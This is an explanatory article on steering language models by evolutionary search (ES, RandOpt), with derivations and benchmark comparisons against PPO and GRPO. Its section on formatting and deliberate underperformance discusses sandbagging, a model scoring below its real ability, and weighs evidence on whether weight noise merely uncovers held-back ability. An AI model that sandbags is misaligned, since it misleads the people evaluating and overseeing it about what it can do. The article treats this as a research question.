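# Steering Trained AI Models by Selection: Evolutionary Search over Weights and Prompts

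## Trained models, variants and scores

Evolutionary search improves something by making many altered versions of it, scoring them, keeping or combining those that score well, and repeating the process from the result. Engineers used it in the 1960s to find shapes with low air resistance. By 2022 researchers were also using it to change the behaviour of trained large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At first they varied only a model's instructions or a small part of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Since 2025 they have also varied all the weights of models with billions of them. Most developers still change a model's behaviour with gradient-based training. Supporters of evolutionary search claim that it can be faster and can alter one behaviour without changing the rest of the model.

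### Weights and gradients

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes some text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. The experiments in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) did much to start the current interest in evolutionary search. They used models with between half a billion and 14 billion weights.

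Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights for a purpose such as following instructions or solving maths problems, using far less data.

Both normally rely on gradients. A single number, the loss, measures how badly the model is doing. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. If a weight has a slope of 2, lowering it by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.002. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes and repeats. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes all the slopes at once, works backwards through the network and has to hold many intermediate results in memory.

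Backpropagation also needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, and many things that developers care about don't change smoothly. For example, an answer to a sum is either right or wrong, and its length is a whole number of characters. A small change to one weight usually leaves both unchanged, but sometimes makes them jump.

### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning can train a model on a reward that has no usable slope. The model, called the "policy", samples several answers, and a program or a second model gives each one a reward. Training then makes the well-rewarded answers more likely by following the slope of the probability that the model assigned to each token.

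*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting samples and taking several rounds of gradient steps on them. Oversized steps can wreck a policy, so PPO tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one (for a language model, each action is a token). It removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. PPO with that band averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With no limit on the ratio, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random.

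PPO usually trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the expected reward, then uses how far the actual reward is above or below that prediction. For a language model, this second network is often about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the second network and instead samples a group of answers to the same question. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if only one of four answers is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, whether or not the token contributed to the result. If all four answers earn the same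 reward, the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than other methods, because it judges each answer only against the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question.

GRPO's standard objective also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. The measure of drift is the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. For a new distribution P and an old distribution Q,

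KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x and the unit is the nat. Suppose the original model answers a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the fine-tuned model answers "yes" 90% of the time. Then the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The order matters: with P and Q swapped, the same example gives 0.51.

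Researchers cannot sum over every text that a model might write, so they sample text from the fine-tuned model and average an estimate over its tokens. DeepSeekMath and Qiu and colleagues both use the estimate r − ln r − 1, where r is the token's old probability divided by its new one. In the example, a "yes" contributes 0.14 and a "no" 2.39, and their average, weighted nine to one, is again 0.37. Qiu and colleagues treat a low KL divergence as a sign that a model has kept its earlier abilities. This is a reasonable rough guide, but the measure counts wanted and unwanted changes alike, and only on the prompts tested.

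### The loop, and four places to put the variation

Selection methods start from a parent, which may be a model or a prompt, and make N variants of it, where N is the population size. They run each variant on a task and score it by a selection criterion, also called fitness or reward. They then keep the best variant or combine several, and the result becomes the parent for the next round. Because the loop uses only the scores, the criterion can be anything that yields a number. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, point out that the weights also need not vary smoothly, so the loop can train networks whose weights are whole numbers.

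*Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) describes the classic procedure, which keeps the best candidates, discards the rest, and produces slightly mutated offspring from the survivors. The evolution strategies (ES) now used on language models instead combine all the variants, moving the parent by the average of their random changes, each weighted by its variant's score.

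In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to answer more briefly, using only two questions. One was "Solve: 3+5=", with the reference answer "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can, with the reference answer "No". The reward was minus the difference in length, in characters, between the reply and the reference answer. For the sum, a reply of "8" scores 0, the maximum, while "3 + 5 = 8" is eight characters too long and scores −8. A reply of "9" also scores 0, because the reward depends only on length.

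Qiu and colleagues varied the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights. In each round, they made 30 variants of the model by adding small random numbers to all its weights, scored the variants on the two questions, and combined the random changes into one update. After up to 1,000 rounds, they tested the model on eight other questions, such as the capital of France and the number of days in a week.

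Someone without access to the weights could vary the prompt instead. The variants would be instructions such as "Answer in one word" or "Give only the result", and the next round would be rewordings of whichever did best. The model never changes, and the search produces a prompt that a person can read and edit.

If two fine-tuned versions of the same model already exist, say one that is terse and one that is good at arithmetic, another way to make variants is to merge them. A merge blends the two models' weights, and the search varies how much of each model goes into each layer. Each variant is then a short list of proportions, so the search covers far fewer numbers than a search over the weights.

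The variation can also be in the outputs. If a developer samples 30 answers from an unchanged model and shows the user only the shortest, the replies become briefer, but every question requires generating 30 answers. The developer can make the effect permanent by fine-tuning the model on the selected answers. DeepSeekMath tested this procedure, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, on maths problems, keeping only correct answers. It worked significantly better when the answers came from the current model than when they all came from the initial model. GRPO similarly scores a batch of answers and favours the better ones, so reinforcement learning already contains a good deal of selection. It differs from ES in using gradients and in where the randomness enters.

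### One draw per model or one draw per token

In reinforcement learning, the model chooses each token at random as it writes, so a 200-token answer involves 200 random draws, with the same weights throughout. Researchers call this exploring in action space. In weight space (or parameter space), a single random draw determines a whole model. Qiu and colleagues had each variant always choose its most probable token, so the perturbation, the random change to the weights, was the only source of randomness. A variant's replies to both training questions then come from the same altered weights, and its score applies to the variant as a whole.

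This helps when answers are long. With 200 draws and one reward at the end, it is hard to tell which draws contributed to the reward. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed under simplifying assumptions that the noise (variance) in a reinforcement-learning gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise in the ES estimate does not depend on the number of steps.

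The drawback of searching over weights is the size of the space. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) derives upper bounds on the number of samples that each approach needs. For weight space the bound grows with d², where d is the number of weights. For action space it grows with p²H⁴, where p is the number of dimensions of a single action and H is the number of steps. Consistent with these bounds, action-space methods did better in the paper's experiments when the network had many more weights than the task had action dimensions, and weight-space methods overtook them as tasks grew longer. Bounds of this kind are a poor guide to what large models can do in practice. For a model with a billion weights, d² is 10¹⁸, which makes weight search look hopeless, but H⁴ is already 10¹² for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning routinely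 copes with such answers.

A population of different models is also more likely to produce at least one correct answer than one model sampled repeatedly. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. If one variant solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, one try from each gives a 91% chance of at least one correct answer. Two tries from a single model that succeeds 50% of the time, the average of the pair, give a 75% chance. This result applies to the population, and Ba and colleagues need further assumptions to show that the updated parent also benefits.

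The two kinds of exploration can be combined. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a method that takes one answer from each of several perturbed models, rewards the answers that agree with the majority, and uses those rewards in a gradient-based update.

### From the wind tunnel to language models

*Evolution Strategies* (2002) dates the decisive early experiment to June 1964, when the task was to find the position in which a jointed plate in a wind tunnel had the least drag. Adjusting one joint at a time failed, as did a gradient-like rule; both got stuck with the plate folded into an S. Making small random changes and keeping only those that reduced drag worked better. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), the method Ingo Rechenberg published in 1965 compared one parent with one offspring and kept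 the better one. Later versions used larger populations. Natural evolution strategies, which Wierstra and colleagues developed from 2008, replaced the population with a probability distribution over candidates and shifted it towards higher expected scores, which amounts to following a gradient estimated from scores alone. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied a simplified form to neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated bodies. With 1,440 parallel workers, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari, one hour of training with their method used about as much computation as a day of A3C, an established reinforcement-learning method, and did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

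Few researchers expected this to carry over to language models. Salimans and colleagues noted that ES resembles measuring slopes in random directions, which should work badly when there are very many directions. But they also noted that the number of weights can double without the problem getting harder, as when a simple model is fed every input twice. The bounds of Vemula and colleagues strengthened the pessimistic view, and for years people used ES to train networks with a few million weights at most. In September 2025 Qiu and colleagues reported that they had tuned every weight of models with billions of them, using 30 variants per round where earlier work had used thousands. Two months later Sarkar and colleagues presented EGGROLL, which speeds up ES about a hundredfold on billion-parameter models with large populations by giving the perturbations a simpler structure. They also trained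 a language model from scratch with populations of up to about a million. Some researchers still doubt that plain ES suits models of this size. In *Hyper-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call its direct use on them "highly ineffective", arguing that most random perturbations are nearly at right angles to any useful direction. Their method starts with a few short gradient-based runs to find directions worth searching.

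## Keeping the best of many random changes to the weights

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reported that a method called RandOpt competes with reinforcement learning on models of up to eight billion weights. RandOpt makes one round of random guesses and keeps the top-scoring variants unchanged, whereas ES would average all the perturbations into one new parent. The result seems to conflict with the argument by Gu and colleagues that most random perturbations are nearly at right angles to any useful direction. If they are right, guessing should fail, and it should fail worst for a method that guesses only once and never moves the parent.

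1. Draw N random seeds (5,000 in the main experiments). A seed is a number from which a computer can regenerate the same long list of random numbers, so each seed stands for one complete perturbation.
2. Give each seed a noise scale σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
3. Build a variant from each seed by adding a random number to every weight of the parent. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
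4. Have every variant answer the same 200 training questions, and score it by the share it gets right.
5. Keep the seeds of the K best variants, usually 50.
6. For each new question, rebuild those K variants, let each give one answer, and return the most common answer.

The search generates one million answers (5,000 × 200) and computes no gradients. The variants can run on separate machines that send back only a score. Gan and Isola later found that their code had given identical noise to weight matrices of the same shape. In a check on a three-billion-weight model, accuracy was 55.6% with independent noise and 54.0% with the original code, so the error made little difference.

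### How common good variants have to be

Gan and Isola define solution density as the share of random perturbations that raise the score by at least some margin. For a score s, a parent with weights θ and a margin m,

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

where ε is the random noise. If each guess succeeds with probability δ, then all N guesses fail with probability (1 − δ)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

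1 − (1 − δ)^N.

With 5,000 guesses, the chance of finding a good enough perturbation is about 99% if one in a thousand is good enough, and about 0.5% if one in a million is. In the one-in-a-million case, a 50% chance would take about 693,000 guesses.

Better scoring cannot get around this. The seeds are random, so the task can affect the result only through which seed is chosen. Identifying one seed out of N takes log₂ N bits, or about 12 bits for 5,000 seeds. Choosing among N variants can therefore make any given kind of variant at most N times as likely as in a single random draw. Keeping 50 seeds out of 5,000 conveys more, about 400 bits, but a single gradient step uses a separate slope for each of several billion weights. RandOpt can therefore work only if good variants are already common near the parent.

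Gan and Isola cite a 2001 paper in which Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found that random guessing solved some of the benchmarks of the time and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy.

### What the best of N gains

Suppose that the variants' scores follow a normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the best of n draws should lie above the average, in standard deviations:

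(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

If scores are normally distributed, the best variant's expected lead over the average is 2.04 standard deviations for 30 variants, 3.24 for 1,000, 3.68 for 5,000 and 4.87 for a million. Going from 1,000 variants to 5,000 takes five times as much computation and adds less than half a standard deviation. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found standard deviations of two to three points when they perturbed certain parts of a seven-billion-weight model. With a standard deviation of two points, the best of 1,000 variants would lead the average by about 6.5 points and the best of a million by about 9.7. The average variant may be worse than the parent, in which case the best variant's gain over the parent would be smaller than its lead over the average.

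Some of the lead is also luck. Suppose the variants' real abilities have a standard deviation of one point, and scoring them on a small set of questions adds random error with a standard deviation of two. The best of 1,000 would then appear to lead by about 7 points, but only about 1.5 of those would be real. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) analyzes this bias in general and links it to the amount of information the selection uses.

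Measurements on real models show a similar gap. In Dufour and colleagues' experiment with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the best single variant gained 11 points on the questions used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) ranked 200 variants of a 1.5-billion-weight model on grade-school maths problems. Among the lower-ranked variants, those with higher selection scores were also more accurate on new questions. Near the top, selection scores rose from about 80% to 88%, while accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68%. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 improved both the best and the worst of their runs by more than two points.

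Searches do sometimes find much better variants. Cendra and colleagues used a statistical model of earlier scores to choose which variant to try next, and ran this search ten times on a model with three billion weights. The selected variants averaged 19.7% on Countdown, but one reached 34.5%. Later runs did not find the region around that variant again, even when they searched the same slice of weight space.

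### Density and specialisation in larger models

Gan and Isola measured solution density, the share of variants that do at least as well as the parent model, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They made 500 variants of each model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%. The share also rose with model size when they counted only variants that beat the parent by at least five points. This is stronger evidence of real improvement, because about half the variants would match or beat the parent if the noise changed scores only by chance. The rise from 0% to about half may therefore show little more than that large models tolerate this amount of noise and small ones do not.

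Next they asked whether the good variants were better at everything or only at particular tasks. They ranked 500 variants on seven tasks covering maths, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and computed

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks).

D is 0 if the variants rank in the same order on every task and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It exceeds 1 if variants that do well on one task tend to do badly on others, and its maximum with seven tasks is 7/6. D rose steadily with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that the variants are specialists. But random scoring error also pushes D towards 1, so D cannot fully distinguish specialists from variants that were lucky on one task.

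To find out where such neighbourhoods come from, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue one-dimensional curves. They then made 1,000 random variants of each network and looked for ones that continued a straight line well. Small perturbations to an untrained network hardly changed its output, and none helped. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so there was almost nothing to improve. When they trained a network on a mixture of waves, lines and steps, its variants produced many different continuations, and some followed the line closely. Selection worked in this setting because the pretraining was varied. It is an open question whether the same holds for language models.

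In *When does RandOpt work?*, Ziming Liu (2026) simplified the problem further by using a network trained only on sine waves. He compared RandOpt with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, at fitting one wave over increasing lengths. Adam was far more accurate at the two shortest lengths, 20 and 40 points. At 100 points RandOpt's error was 0.08 and Adam's was 0.23, and at 200 and 400 points RandOpt was slightly more accurate. On long sequences Adam tended to settle on outputs near zero, which give a tolerable average error but don't follow the wave. Liu suggests that gradients work well when the starting weights are already close to a solution, but stop being useful when a long chain of predictions makes the loss rugged. He warns that the results changed with the random seed and that he did not tune either method systematically.

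### Results against PPO, GRPO and ES

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO, GRPO and ES at roughly equal training compute. By their estimate, GRPO uses four times as much computation per answer as RandOpt, and PPO seven times as much, because gradient methods also need backward passes and extra networks. The match is loose, since their published settings give PPO only about half of RandOpt's total compute.

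The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five tasks. OlympiadBench contains competition maths problems, MBPP tests writing short Python programs, and ROCStories tests putting five shuffled sentences in order. The row for a single surviving variant comes from *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026).

| Method | Answers per question | Countdown | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | MBPP | ROCStories |
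|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 1 | 10.0 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 | 54.7 |
| PPO | 1 | 35.3 | 83.1 | 34.4 | 76.3 | 49.0 |
| GRPO | 1 | 32.6 | 83.2 | 29.0 | 77.0 | 56.3 |
| ES | 1 | 55.6 | 85.8 | 36.4 | 77.2 | 64.5 |
| RandOpt, best variant only | 1 | 10.4 | 81.4 | 30.3 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| RandOpt, vote of 50 | 50 | 58.4 | 87.1 | 39.2 | 75.9 | 56.5 |
| ES, vote of 50 | 50 | 61.9 | 87.9 | 39.7 | 76.3 | 55.0 |

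With 50 votes, RandOpt beats PPO and GRPO on four of the five tasks, but in that comparison PPO and GRPO answer each question only once, and voting helps them too. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, another open model, Gan and Isola found that a 50-answer vote raised PPO, GRPO and ES from between 68% and 71% to about 79%, compared with 85% for RandOpt.

The best variant alone does little better than the unchanged model on most of these tasks. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues put the gain at 0.3 points and Cendra and colleagues put it at 4.6, while the original paper's figures imply about 9. In all three papers, the vote does considerably better than the best variant alone.

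RandOpt also depends on the starting model. It gave no improvement on GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion weights, and almost none on models without pretraining. On Countdown, its accuracy rose quickly with model size, starting at about 1.5 billion weights, and its advantage over the unchanged models then shrank as those models improved. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of N before levelling off, much as the slow growth of the best of N would suggest.

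### Nearby experts, or a vote among varied answers

Gan and Isola take these results as evidence that many task experts lie close to a large pretrained model in weight space. Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains but explain them more simply. In their account, perturbing the weights makes the answers vary, selection removes the bad perturbations, and voting on the remaining answers produces the rest of the gain.

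To test this, they left the weights alone and changed only the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Each variant was a fixed list of random numbers, one per token, added to the logits at every step and on every question. This makes some tokens slightly more likely throughout and others slightly less likely, but it cannot add any new reasoning. Selection and voting worked exactly as in RandOpt. The difference between the two methods was within statistical error on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Changing the logits did significantly better on three of the remaining six and significantly worse on the other three.

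For strong models, even the selection may be unnecessary. Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the unchanged OLMo model with ordinary randomness and took a vote, which scored 92.0% on Countdown, compared with 91.8% for RandOpt. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting with the unchanged model, which made RandOpt look much better. Selection did help weaker models. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, plain voting scored 24.9% on Countdown, RandOpt 33.2% and the selected logit changes 40.4%.

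The two accounts are partly compatible. Dufour and colleagues found that the 50 best perturbations were no more alike in direction than random ones, but they say their results do not rule out useful structure in the weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing perturbations in pairs could not reveal such structure, because any two random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost at right angles. They instead split the 50 best perturbations into two halves and tested whether both halves varied along the same few directions. The overlap was greater than chance in all 25 model and task combinations they tried. So the weights around a model do seem to contain some shared structure, but the large gains from RandOpt don't depend on it.

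*Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (Lžičař, 2026) adds that good variants can be common but hard to identify. Lžičař searched for variants of a seven-billion-weight model within a few chosen directions. When he picked the winner before seeing the test results, these searches beat ordinary random search on two sets of Countdown questions and lost to it on two others. The searches looked better when he used the test results to pick the winner, but that isn't possible in practice.

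### Formatting and deliberate underperformance

A variant can score higher on GSM8K without solving more problems, because the prompt asks for the final answer after a particular marker and a strict checker rejects a correct number that appears elsewhere. Gan and Isola separated formatting gains from solving gains on 1,319 test questions with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The RandOpt ensemble got 86.7% right. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from questions that it had got wrong. The ensemble also lost 0.7 points on questions that the original model had answered correctly. About three-fifths of the improvement therefore came from formatting, as did most of GRPO's. These figures imply that the original model passed the strict check only about 56% of the time. It scored 79.8% in the main comparison, so the proportions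 there may differ.

On the chemistry task, a model can score higher without getting better at classifying reactions. The model had to assign reactions to one of ten classes, and always naming the most common class would score 31.9%. In Dufour and colleagues' reproduction, RandOpt raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model from 6.3% to exactly 31.9%.

Gan and Isola also considered sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, perhaps because of how developers trained it. Random noise might disrupt whatever holds the model back, making the recovered ability look like a newly found expert. Their main evidence against this is that RandOpt improved OLMo-3-7B before any instruction training, even though the model's published data and training methods contain no deliberate sandbagging. Its score rose from 9.8% to 30.2% on Countdown and from 31.3% to 59.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition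 problems. They add that small models, which are unlikely to sandbag, improved too, and that RandOpt usually beat voting with the unchanged model. The comparison with voting is weaker evidence, because a model that consistently held back would also give wrong answers when it voted, and Dufour and colleagues' stronger voting results cast doubt on RandOpt's advantage.

### From fifty models back to one

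Answering each question with a RandOpt ensemble takes 50 times as much computation as with a single model. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits maths problems but not essays.

Gan and Isola reduced the compute needed by distillation, which trains one model to imitate the output of others. Their 50 best variants wrote 25,000 worked solutions to 500 training questions. Gan and Isola then fine-tuned the original model on the solutions to the harder questions, using about 2% as much compute as the search. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-weight model's score rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the ensemble. The three-billion-weight model's score rose from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for its ensemble. Fine-tuning uses gradients, so the full procedure is no longer gradient-free.

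Zhang and colleagues avoid gradients by combining the perturbations. Good perturbations share a family of directions but often have no common average direction, so a plain average cancels much of their effect. The researchers' method, CoRP, takes an average weighted by score and then gives more weight to the perturbations that agree with it. CoRP keeps the result only if accuracy also improves on separate questions, and otherwise returns the original model. With 500 perturbations instead of 5,000, it gained an average of 8.1 points across five models and five tasks. This is more than half the gain of the 50-model ensemble, and CoRP's final model answers each question only once.

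Distillation also makes it possible to repeat the search. In *Iterative RandOpt*, Gan and Isola (2026) perturb a model, distil the best variants into it, and then perturb the distilled model. After four rounds, a single seven-billion-weight OLMo model scored 92.9% on GSM8K, while ES levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation.

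## Evolution strategies: averaging variants by their scores

Evolution strategies (ES) make variants the same way RandOpt does, but in Gan and Isola's comparison, the single model ES produced did far better on Countdown than RandOpt's best single variant. ES runs for hundreds of rounds instead of one. It also uses every variant's score, including low scores, to work out where to move the parent, and then discards the variants.

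### The average score of a neighbourhood

ES tries to raise the average score of the variants around the parent:

J(θ) = E[ R(θ + σε) ].

Here θ is the list of all the parent's weights, and ε is a list of random numbers of the same length, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise scale σ sets the size of the perturbation, so θ + σε is one variant. R is a variant's score, and E is the average over all possible draws of ε.

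Averaging turns a jagged score into a smooth one. Suppose a model has a single weight and answers a question correctly whenever that weight is above 0, so that R jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. If the weight is at −σ, the score has no useful slope, because a tiny change in either direction leaves the answer wrong. But about 16% of the variants land above 0, so J is about 0.16. Moving the parent to 0 would raise J to 0.5, and moving it to +σ would raise J to about 0.84. Salimans and colleagues compare this to blurring the original score.

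The blur also changes what counts as a good model. The basic algorithm never scores the parent itself during training. Weights that score very well but score badly after a small change have a lower J than weights that score less well themselves but have fairly good neighbours in every direction. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Best Guess* that ES therefore pushes models towards weights that tolerate perturbation.

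### A slope for a score that has none

J has a slope even where R does not, and random variants are enough to estimate it. Take a model with one weight again, and write x for a variant's weight, θ + σε. J is then the score of each possible x, multiplied by the probability density of drawing that x and added up over all of them:

J(θ) = ∫ R(x) p(x) dx, where p(x) = exp( −(x − θ)² / 2σ² ) / (σ√(2π)).

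The parent's weight θ appears only in p. Moving the parent leaves the score of any particular x as it was and changes only how often that x comes up. To find the slope of J, one therefore differentiates p and leaves R alone. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(x) · (x − θ)/σ², and because x − θ equals σε, this is p(x) · ε/σ. Putting it back into the integral gives

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[ ε R(θ + σε) ],

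where ∇J is the gradient of J. The same steps work for every weight of a larger model, since each weight has its own independent noise.

The formula holds in the one-weight example. With the parent at −σ, only variants with ε above 1 earn a point, and the average of ε × R is 0.24. The formula therefore gives a slope of 0.24/σ, which matches the slope of the smoothed curve at that point.

The derivation doesn't require R to be differentiable, so R can be any rule that produces a number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scores a model's direct answer to a question together with its separate "meta answer" about its own knowledge. The paper argues that ordinary gradient training cannot directly optimise the agreement between the two answers, because it corrects the model one example at a time. A reinforcement-learning reward could also cover both answers, so the advantage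 of ES here is mainly convenience.

### From the formula to the update

No one can average over all possible perturbations, so ES draws N of them and computes

(1/(Nσ)) Σ R_n ε_n,

where R_n is the score of variant n, ε_n is its perturbation, and the sum runs over all N variants. Ba and colleagues note that this estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions it averages out to the true gradient of J, though not to the gradient of the parent's own score.

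A single estimate from raw scores can still be very noisy. If every variant solves about 60% of the problems, give or take one percentage point, all the perturbations get nearly the same weight, and their weighted sum is mostly noise. Subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change the expected result, because ε averages zero. Subtracting 60% here would reduce the noise by a factor of about 60.

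Qiu and colleagues subtract the population's average score and then divide by its standard deviation. This turns each score into a z-score:

Z_n = (R_n − R_mean) / R_sd.

The update that moves the parent is then

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Z_n ε_n.

The learning rate α sets the size of the step and absorbs the factor 1/σ. Z is calculated in the same way as the advantage in GRPO, but over whole models instead of over the answers to one question. Later comparisons of ES with reinforcement learning, such as *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), use the same update.

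Dividing the scores by their standard deviation keeps the step size steady across tasks with different scoring scales, but also when the variants' scores differ only by luck. With the settings Qiu and colleagues used, a typical weight moves by about α/√N, or 0.00009, in every round, whether or not the scores contain any information.

Ba and colleagues compared several designs and found that z-scoring was key to successful training. Salimans and colleagues had used ranks instead, so that one exceptional variant could not dominate the update. They had also scored each perturbation together with its mirror image, −ε. Ba and colleagues found no advantage in this pairing for reasoning tasks, where rewards are discrete.

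### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and only the first affects the score, which rises by one point for every σ that the first weight increases. Four variants give these results:

| Perturbation | Score relative to the parent | Z | Z × first number | Z × second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1.26 | 1.26 | −1.26 |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.32 | −0.63 |
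| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | −0.24 |

The parent moves in the direction (0.79, −0.24), which is mostly the useful direction. The worst variant contributes as much to the change in the first weight as the best one, because its negative z-score reverses its perturbation. Keeping only the best variant would have moved the parent by (1, 0.5), with more irrelevant change per unit of useful change.

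The −0.24 is due to chance in these four draws. Another four might give a positive number, and over many rounds the changes to the second weight would tend to cancel. Within one round, this noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In a model with billions of weights, it affects every weight that doesn't matter for the task, which is why few researchers expected 30 variants to be enough.

The example works almost as well with a score that has no slope. Suppose a variant earns 1 point if its first weight is higher than the parent's and 0 otherwise. The four variants score 1, 0, 1 and 0, their z-scores are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the averaged direction is (0.75, −0.25).

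### Running it on a large model

A model with seven billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, so storing 30 perturbations of the same size would take more than 400 gigabytes. Qiu and colleagues (ICML 2026) avoid this by storing only random seeds, as Salimans and colleagues had done for much smaller networks.

At the start of each round, the program draws 30 seeds and divides them among parallel processes, each of which holds a copy of the parent. For each of its seeds, a process resets its random number generator with that seed, then goes through the model layer by layer, generating noise for each layer and adding it directly to the weights. The altered model answers the training problems and receives a score. The process then resets the generator with the same seed, regenerates the noise and subtracts it, which restores the parent. The process never needs more than one layer's worth of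 memory beyond the model itself.

Once the main process has all 30 scores, it computes the z-scores. It then goes through the seeds once more, regenerates each perturbation layer by layer, multiplies it by Z and α/N, and adds it to the parent. The other processes then copy the new weights. All variants use greedy decoding, which means they always pick the most probable token.

The main experiments used σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30, and ran for 500 rounds with 200 training problems. If every variant answers all the problems in every round, the total is three million answers. Qiu and colleagues deliberately left out common refinements, including ranks, mirrored pairs and the Adam optimiser.

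The code differs from the formula in two ways. First, the generator restarts with the same seed at every layer, so the noise in different layers is partly the same, much as in Gan and Isola's RandOpt code. In preliminary tests, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant difference from fully independent noise. Second, the code rounds the weights, which may matter more. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that storing weights in the 16-bit format fp16 instead of bf16 improved accuracy on some tasks. A likely reason is that fp16 has finer spacing. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring fp16 numbers are about 0.000015 apart, while neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, which is more than the typical change in one round.

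### Countdown

The main test was Countdown. In one problem, the model had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. The reward was one point for a correct expression, plus a tenth of a point for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. After 400 rounds of ES, a model with three billion weights correctly answered this problem with 49 − (73 − 41). Earlier in its reasoning it had tried 49 + 41 − 73, which also makes 17, but it miscalculated 49 + 41 as 80 and moved on. Such errors don't lower the reward as long as the final expression is correct.

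The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gave these accuracies on 2,000 test problems, in per cent:

| Model | Untrained | ES | PPO | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 37.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 60.5 | 20.1 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 66.8 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 52.8 |
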